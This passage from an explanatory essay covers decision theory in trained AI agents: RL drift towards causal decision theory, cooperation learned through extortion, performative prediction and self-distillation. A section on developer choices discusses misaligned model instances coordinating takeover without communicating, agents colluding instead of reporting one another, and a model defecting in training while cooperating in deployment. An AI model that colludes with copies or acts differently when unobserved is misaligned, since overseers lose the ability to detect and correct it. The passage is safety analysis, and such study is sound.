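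The result depends on exploration. If a learner stops trying an action, its estimate for that action may stay wrong forever. For that case, Bell and colleagues prove only a weaker result, which allows permanent one-boxing. Similarly, when all 16 answers in a group cooperate, there is no defection for training to reinforce.

Sometimes a learner can't settle on any policy. For the two identical delivery agents, the only ratifiable policy is to take each road half the time. But an ε-greedy learner, which takes the action it rates highest except for occasional random choices, never chooses evenly. Once road A looks better, both agents usually take it and meet in a jam. Their estimate for A falls until B looks better, and then both switch to B. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner also fails to settle in Death in Damascus, which has the same structure.

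Softmax learners choose actions with probabilities that vary smoothly with their estimates of each action's value. In experiments with a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, they reliably found the right mixture of actions if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners never settle, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy when they get near it.

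The pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high don't contradict the theorem, because their estimates for the actions they rarely took were inaccurate.

Bell and colleagues left other learning algorithms for future work, including the kind used on Kimi, which adjusts the probabilities of answers directly. The calculation with 2q − p shows that these methods have the same tendency in the running game. Estimating the value of whole policies instead would, in principle, avoid the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the 2021 results as a reason to do this. For small Newcomb-like problems, it presents an agent that plans for the worst case among several possible models of its environment. Neither approach is yet a practical way to train a large language model.

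### Cooperation through mutual pressure

Reinforcement learning can also teach agents to cooperate when each is scored only on its own payoff. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on the running game, repeated for 100 rounds. Each network could see the full history of the current match.

The learners played half their matches against another learner and half against opponents with fixed strategies. Each fixed opponent had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the learners which kind of opponent they faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other under two quite different training methods.

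Weis and colleagues then broke the process into stages to find out why.

1. **Adapting within a match.** They trained a network only against the fixed opponents. It learned to work out from the first rounds what kind of opponent it had and to switch to the best reply, without any change to its weights.
2. **Exploiting the adaptation.** They froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned *extortion*, a way of playing that makes cooperation the other player's best option while keeping most of the gains for itself.
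3. **Extortion on both sides.** They let two extortionists train against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within a match, and the updates to their weights reinforced this.

Suppose an extortionist always defects after its opponent defects, but cooperates only 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates. An opponent that always defects gets about 0 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. An opponent that adapts will therefore learn to cooperate for 0.2 points per round, while the extortionist gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Extortion works only on an opponent that adapts, since one that always defects can't be pushed into cooperating.

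When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents from training, or told each learner at the start who its opponent was, the learners ended up defecting. In both cases, they no longer needed to work out how their opponent played.

This route to cooperation is causal, since a player cooperates now because its move will affect what the other does in later rounds. A CDT agent would accept that reason, and the two players need not be alike. In the second failure, learners defected when told they faced another learner, even though they then had better evidence that the other player was similar than when they had to guess. If they had been cooperating because they expected similar agents to choose alike, this information should not have led them to defect.

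The correlation could matter in one of the two training methods, a practical approximation of Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents that plans by predicting its own actions and its opponent's together. But the other method has no model that makes these joint predictions, and it also led to cooperation in the main experiment, so counting the correlation can't be necessary for that result. That method was less stable when two extortionists trained only against each other, and some runs fell back to mutual defection.

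Weis and colleagues argue that language models are well suited to this process because they already learn from varied data and adapt to their input. The researchers have not tested it on large language models, however, and learning to play repeated games well would not settle what a model should do when it meets a copy only once. This kind of training could teach a model to cooperate, and the kind that Kimi received could teach it to defect, without the two results contradicting each other.

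### What developers could train for

The leading models mostly favour evidential or functional answers, as the previous section described. One of the benchmark's developers, commenting on the Kimi note, took this as a sign that AI companies don't yet do much of the multi-agent training that would push models towards CDT. If companies do more of it, they will influence their models' decision theories whether or not they intend to.

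A company has practical reasons to want its agents to cooperate with their copies. Agents that share a codebase or a budget can waste a lot of effort if each pursues its own subtask at the others' expense. The Kimi note also warns that "turf wars" between CDT agents could destabilise a company's internal security. The researchers argue that, over the longer term, CDT overlooks ways of cooperating that may matter for avoiding the worst outcomes.

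But the same ability could help AI systems cooperate against people. The note acknowledges that misaligned models that follow CDT might find it harder to carry out takeover strategies that require many instances to act together without communicating. Duclaux and colleagues' example of one agent that is supposed to report another raises a similar concern on a smaller scale. One reader of the note called the drift towards CDT one of the few effects of reinforcement learning that make models safer by default.

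That safety benefit depends on the model carrying its habits from training into deployment. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that a model could follow FDT throughout and still defect in training but cooperate in deployment, if it reasoned that its actions are evidence about its surroundings only in deployment. Kimi's change of opinion is some evidence against this, since a model that had merely adapted to its training environment would not have needed to change its views on abstract questions. But this evidence comes from a single model, which was not trying to protect its views.

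A company that wants to keep its model from drifting towards CDT could teach it a different procedure before the games begin. The Kimi note suggests having the model work out which policy it would selfishly want every instance in its position to follow, and then follow that policy. In the running game, the model would then always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce.

This defence is harder to maintain when the best shared policy is random. If defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 2, a shared policy that cooperated with probability p would average 3p − 2p², which is highest when p is 75%. A quarter of the answers should then defect, and training would reinforce those answers. If defecting earned 10 points, as in half of Kimi's prompts, the best rate of cooperation would be only about 56%. A model that can't randomise reliably would gradually learn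 to convince itself that this was one of the occasions for defecting. The note proposes giving the model an outside source of random numbers.

Developers could also do nearly the opposite and tell the model to reason by CDT in these games. The model might then attribute its defections to the instruction and stop defecting once the instruction is gone. The researchers warn that this could backfire by producing many more defections for training to reinforce. They have not tried either remedy, and propose that one team try to induce sympathy for CDT through realistic training while another tries to prevent it.

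Who assigns the scores also matters. In *Approval-Directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-Like Problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each action by its expected value. The agent and the overseer can follow different decision theories. For example, if the overseer follows EDT and scores the agent's move against a copy before seeing the result, it will give cooperation the higher score. Even a CDT agent would then cooperate, because its move causes the score.

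Companies may have little commercial reason to train their agents to cooperate with agents other than their own. Readers of the Kimi note disagreed about whether training a company's own agents to cooperate would be enough to change a model's general outlook. One expected that rewarding copies for cooperating would make models more sympathetic to EDT and FDT, by the same process that moved Kimi the other way. Another thought a model might learn only to act as its developer would want, which would give it a reason to cooperate with that developer's other agents but not with a similar agent from elsewhere. Repeating Kimi's training with joint scores and asking the same questions afterwards could help settle this.

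Training a model to defect against its copies would also not be enough to prevent collusion. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate through repeated dealings alone, so a company would have to limit how often its agents meet and what they can observe of each other's behaviour as well.

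## When is an agent's action evidence about its environment?

Suppose that, in a log of past decisions, agents who took a certain action nearly always did well and those who didn't nearly always did badly. A new agent can't infer from the log alone whether it will do well by taking the same action. The pattern could have arisen because something predicted the agents' actions and prepared their outcomes accordingly, because people reacted to how the agents behaved, or because a hidden cause drove both the actions and the outcomes. In the last case, copying the action may achieve nothing.

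### A predictor that reads the policy

An environment is *policy-dependent* if the result of an action depends on the agent's policy as well as on the action. Newcomb's problem has this form when the predictor examines the policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses a version in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor reads p. If the predictor's accuracy is α, it fills the opaque box with probability

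(2α − 1)p + (1 − α).

The agent gets $10 whenever that box is full and another $1 whenever it takes both boxes. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore changes its average payoff by 10(2α − 1) − 1 = 20α − 11 dollars, which is positive when the accuracy α is above 55%. At 90% accuracy, an agent averages $9 if it always takes one box and $2 if it always takes both.

For any fixed p, taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking one. An agent that holds its policy fixed while comparing actions therefore takes both, like the learners Bell and colleagues studied.

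An infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies instead. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author set out infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents whose hypotheses probably don't include the truth. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees require the hypotheses to include it, a condition known as the grain of truth.

1. It keeps a set of possible environments. Where it has grounds for assigning probabilities, it averages over the possibilities as a Bayesian would. Where it has none, it leaves them as a bare set, which economists call *Knightian uncertainty*.
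2. For each policy it might follow, it works out the expected reward in every environment in the set and keeps the lowest figure. An environment's behaviour may depend on the policy.
3. It follows the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
4. After an observation, it updates the probabilities within each environment. It also keeps a record of the reward it had expected in the cases the observation has ruled out, so that a plan that looked best beforehand doesn't look worse afterwards merely because of the update.

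Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Either probability may change at any time for unknown reasons. The agent chooses the second machine, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It stays there even if the first has paid better for a long time, because the odds could change on the next play.

In the Newcomb test, the simulated agent found the best policy at every level of accuracy. The researchers report that the same approach works in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, including cases where the best policy chooses at random. However, they gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had only one environment to consider and nothing to learn. Planning for the worst case therefore made no difference, and the agent succeeded because it compared policies. An EDT agent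 with the same information would also take one box whenever the accuracy was above 55%. The test shows how an agent can use the knowledge that something predicts it, but not how it could learn this.

Planning for the worst case did matter in another of the paper's tests, which involved no predictor. It helps an agent whose beliefs may be badly wrong, but can lower the score of one whose beliefs are about right. One arm of a gambling machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better arm also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had put the figure at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent that started with the right figure did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall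 from the best policy was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent.

### Data that react to the model

Most organisations that deploy a model deal with people who respond to what it does, rather than with a predictor. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

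Their main tool is a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's error on a data point z. There are then two ways for a model to be the best one:

- A **stable** model θ_S has the lowest average error on the data that its own deployment produces. It minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S).
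- An **optimal** model θ_O has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. It minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

Testing whether a model is stable means comparing it with other models on the same data, much as testing whether a choice is ratifiable means comparing it with other actions under the same prediction.

A small example, which adapts a biased coin from Perdomo and colleagues, shows how the two can differ. A bank sorts applicants into a risky and a safe group. Its model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the risky group and 0.5 − θ for the safe one. Because the bank sets interest rates by these predictions, the actual rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The average squared error in each group works out to

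0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

| Model | θ | Predicted default rate, risky group | Actual default rate, risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from θ = 0 | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the bank starts with the model in the first row and keeps refitting it to the latest defaults, its prediction for the risky group goes from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at the stable value of 75%. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, which pushes risky borrowers towards default and safe ones away from it. This lowers the error because outcomes that are closer to certain are easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the size of the error, and risky borrowers would be better off with the stable model.

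The difference between the two models is small here because the borrowers react only mildly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for well-behaved error measures, retraining converges when a small change in the model produces a small enough change in the data, and that the stable and optimal models are then close together. With stronger reactions, there may be no stable model. Suppose a traffic forecast is a number between 0 (no jam) and 1 (jam), and drivers avoid the road if the forecast is above 1/2, so there is a jam only if the forecast is 1/2 or lower. If the forecaster always refits to the latest outcome, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

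*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proved that choosing at random among several models solves this problem. If a learning algorithm's long-run average error is about as low as that of the best single model on the same data, then a random choice among all the models it has produced is approximately stable, no matter how the data react to the models. In the traffic example, the forecaster could refit to the average of all past outcomes. Its forecasts would then be 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2, with a jam every other day. The proof guarantees only stability, because it compares the algorithm with other models on data that the algorithm's own models produced.

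*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on outcomes it strongly influences. For example, a video platform might show people more of the videos it expects them to watch, so that a video's watch time equals its quality plus β times its predicted watch time. If β is 2, each round of retraining roughly doubles the predictions, so they never converge. Adding a penalty of strength δ on large predictions divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. If δ is 4, the predictions converge to a third of each video's quality. These predictions are wrong about watch time but still rank the videos correctly.

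This result requires the platform to influence all videos equally. In Hardt's more general version, predictions settle at quality/(1 + δ − β), where β can vary between videos. The prediction for a video of quality 1 with β = 2 then settles at 0.33, while the prediction for a video of quality 0.8 with β = 3 settles at 0.40, so the lower-quality video ranks higher.

The same analysis applies to language models that learn from text written by their predecessors. Hardt's calculation, which ignores sampling error, covers the case where a tenth of each training set is fresh text from a fixed source and the previous model wrote the rest. The gap between the model and that source then shrinks by 10% per round. With no fresh text, the gap does not shrink, because each model learns to reproduce the last one.

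### Experts who knew where the prize was

In the lending example, deploying a different model would change the default rate. A correlation that comes from a hidden cause can look equally strong in the data, but an agent can't use it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert always opens that box. A model then learns from records that show which box each expert opened and what was inside, but not that anyone told the experts anything.

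1. When the model has to act, it doesn't know where the prize is. Experts opened each box half the time, so it picks one at random, say the left.
2. It adds this choice to its history and predicts what comes next. In the records, everyone who opened the left box found a prize.
3. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty. Half the time it finds a frog.

Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*, because the model treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is. The calculation has the same form as the one with the friendly and hostile models in the first section:

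P(prize | left) = P(prize is on the left | left) = 1

P(prize | do(left)) = P(prize is on the left) = 1/2

Their remedy is for the model to treat its observations as evidence and its own past actions as interventions. It can then learn from an action's effects without treating its choice of that action as evidence about the environment.

The difference builds up when the model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert who supplied the model's information knew the best arm and pulled it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model first pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

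- If it counts its own choice as evidence, arm 3 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each other arm 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, although the arm has just failed to pay.
- If it ignores the fact that it chose arm 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the probability falls to 8%.

In one simulated run, a model that counted its own choices as evidence pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though arm 1 was the best. Two of the three runs with this approach settled on a wrong arm. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm.

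Training a model to make this distinction from recordings alone is hard. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then asking the expert, who still knows the hidden fact, what they would have done at that point. A recording doesn't show what the expert would have done once the model has departed from it, and adding more recordings doesn't fix this. Sometimes imitation works anyway. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact criterion, based on a causal diagram, for when a learner can successfully imitate an expert who sees more than it does. Delusions also matter little when the model's observations soon reveal whatever the expert knew.

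### Language models that believe their own guesses

A language model's earlier words are actions too. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is asked about a research paper and guesses that the author is Maxwell. People who write an author's name have usually looked it up, so a name in human text is good evidence of who the author is. Once its own guess is part of the text, the model may continue as though Maxwell really were the author.

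Practice can solve this, but a larger model or more of the same text wouldn't, because the model already predicts that text correctly. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time and the other five varied, but the experts always knew the full code. The network learned to predict that its own attempts would open the lock too. The researchers then trained it on those attempts, with the failures marked. A measure of how far its predictions were from the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network opened the lock only slightly more often, 17% of the time instead of 16%, but it predicted much more accurately whether it had succeeded.

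A model can also be wrong about what its own action implies about its later actions. In a card game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so a model that imitates those winners starts with a diamond only a third of the time. If it did start with a diamond, it would play two more and always win. It usually starts with a heart because most of the random players who started with a diamond played a heart later and lost.

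If the model retrains on its own wins, the share of games it opens with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining converges to the best policy in any game of limited length with finitely many situations and actions, if the original policy has some chance of taking every action.

Large language models show a related weakness. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, and very large models were affected too. In human text, earlier mistakes suggest that the writer is careless and will make more. But the researchers inserted these errors, so they were not evidence of the models' ability. The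 finding fits the theory of delusions, although Sinha and colleagues explain it more simply as the models' tendency to continue a text in the most likely way.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations, which would be consistent with the padlock experiment. But the record also left out the models' earlier reasoning, which could explain the result instead, and Sinha and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct.

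### Teachers who have seen the answer

The prize problem has reappeared in *on-policy self-distillation*, a popular way of training language models in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, which has seen the solution, shows at each word what it would have written. Robert and Qader (2026) report in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that more than two hundred works now build on this idea, and that one risk is that the student comes to rely on information it won't have later.

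Even a teacher that always succeeds can teach its student nothing. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which a string of zeros and ones is correct only if all its digits are the same. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's attempt and writes that digit in every position, so it always succeeds. The student can't see that digit in advance. Averaged over the cases that look the same to the student, the teacher writes 0 and 1 equally often, as the student already did. With ten digits, the student still succeeds only once in 512 attempts.

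*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a small model had started a problem badly, a teacher with the solution recovered a correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student. The student can at best learn the teacher's average behaviour, which may leave it less certain than before. It may also learn to sound too certain. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of doubt, and warns of confident wrong answers.

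*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the method works when the teacher's extra information is a rule that holds across problems, and fails when it is specific to one problem. Likewise, if the prize were always on the left, a model could learn this from the experts, but if the prize moves every time, the model can learn only that experts go left half the time.

### Does the link still operate?

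These cases suggest that an agent should test any correlation it finds in data by checking whether the link that produced it still operates when the agent itself chooses.

| Correlation in the data | Link that produced it | Does it operate when the agent chooses? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts open the box with the prize | Somebody told the experts where it was | No, nobody told the agent |
| Copies make the same choice | One model ran twice on the same input | Yes, the agent's choice is that model's output |
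| Agents that take one box find it full | The predictor read their policies | Yes, if it read the policy the agent now follows |
| Default rates shift after the bank changes its model | The bank sets interest rates by the model's predictions | Yes, while the bank keeps doing so |
| Smokers in the lesion example get cancer | The lesion makes people want to smoke | Only if it affects the decision in a way the agent can't notice |

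In the prize example, the agent's choice is not evidence about the prize, because it does not depend on the prize as the expert's choice did. With a copy, the agent's deliberation is part of the process that made their choices match in the past, so its choice is still evidence about the copy's. This may not hold if a developer has since fine-tuned one of the two, if their prompts now differ, or if each draws its action separately from a policy that the agent already knows.

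An agent can't apply the test by looking at the correlation alone. Suppose an assistant had put the prize in whichever box the expert had just chosen. The records would be identical, but an agent playing under the same rules would be right to expect a prize every time. As Ortega and colleagues stress, working out an intervention's effect requires knowing what causes what.

Their remedy is also too broad for an agent that wants to take genuine correlations into account. Treating all its own actions as interventions removes the agent's delusion about the prize, but it also discards the evidence those actions give about its copy, a loss that only a causal decision theorist would accept.

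An EDT agent can also avoid the delusion by conditioning on everything it knows about its choice. If an expert opened the left box, that is strong evidence that the prize is there. If the agent opened it without having been told where the prize was, its choice is no evidence, so the conditional probability of a prize is 1/2 without using interventions. Even with this conditioning, the agent's cooperation is still evidence about a copy that runs the same model on the same input. The model in the prize example went wrong because its records didn't distinguish its own choices from an expert's. Training on its own attempts, as in the padlock experiment, supplies the missing information.

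An agent that doesn't know how its data arose could therefore record what follows its own choices. After a few frogs, it would stop expecting a prize every time. But it has to make those choices in its usual way. If the agent and its copy each tossed a coin to decide, their moves would match only by chance, and the agent would wrongly conclude that its ordinary choices are no evidence about its copy's. Randomised experiments are the standard way to find out what an action causes, but they work by removing the correlation that this agent needs to test.
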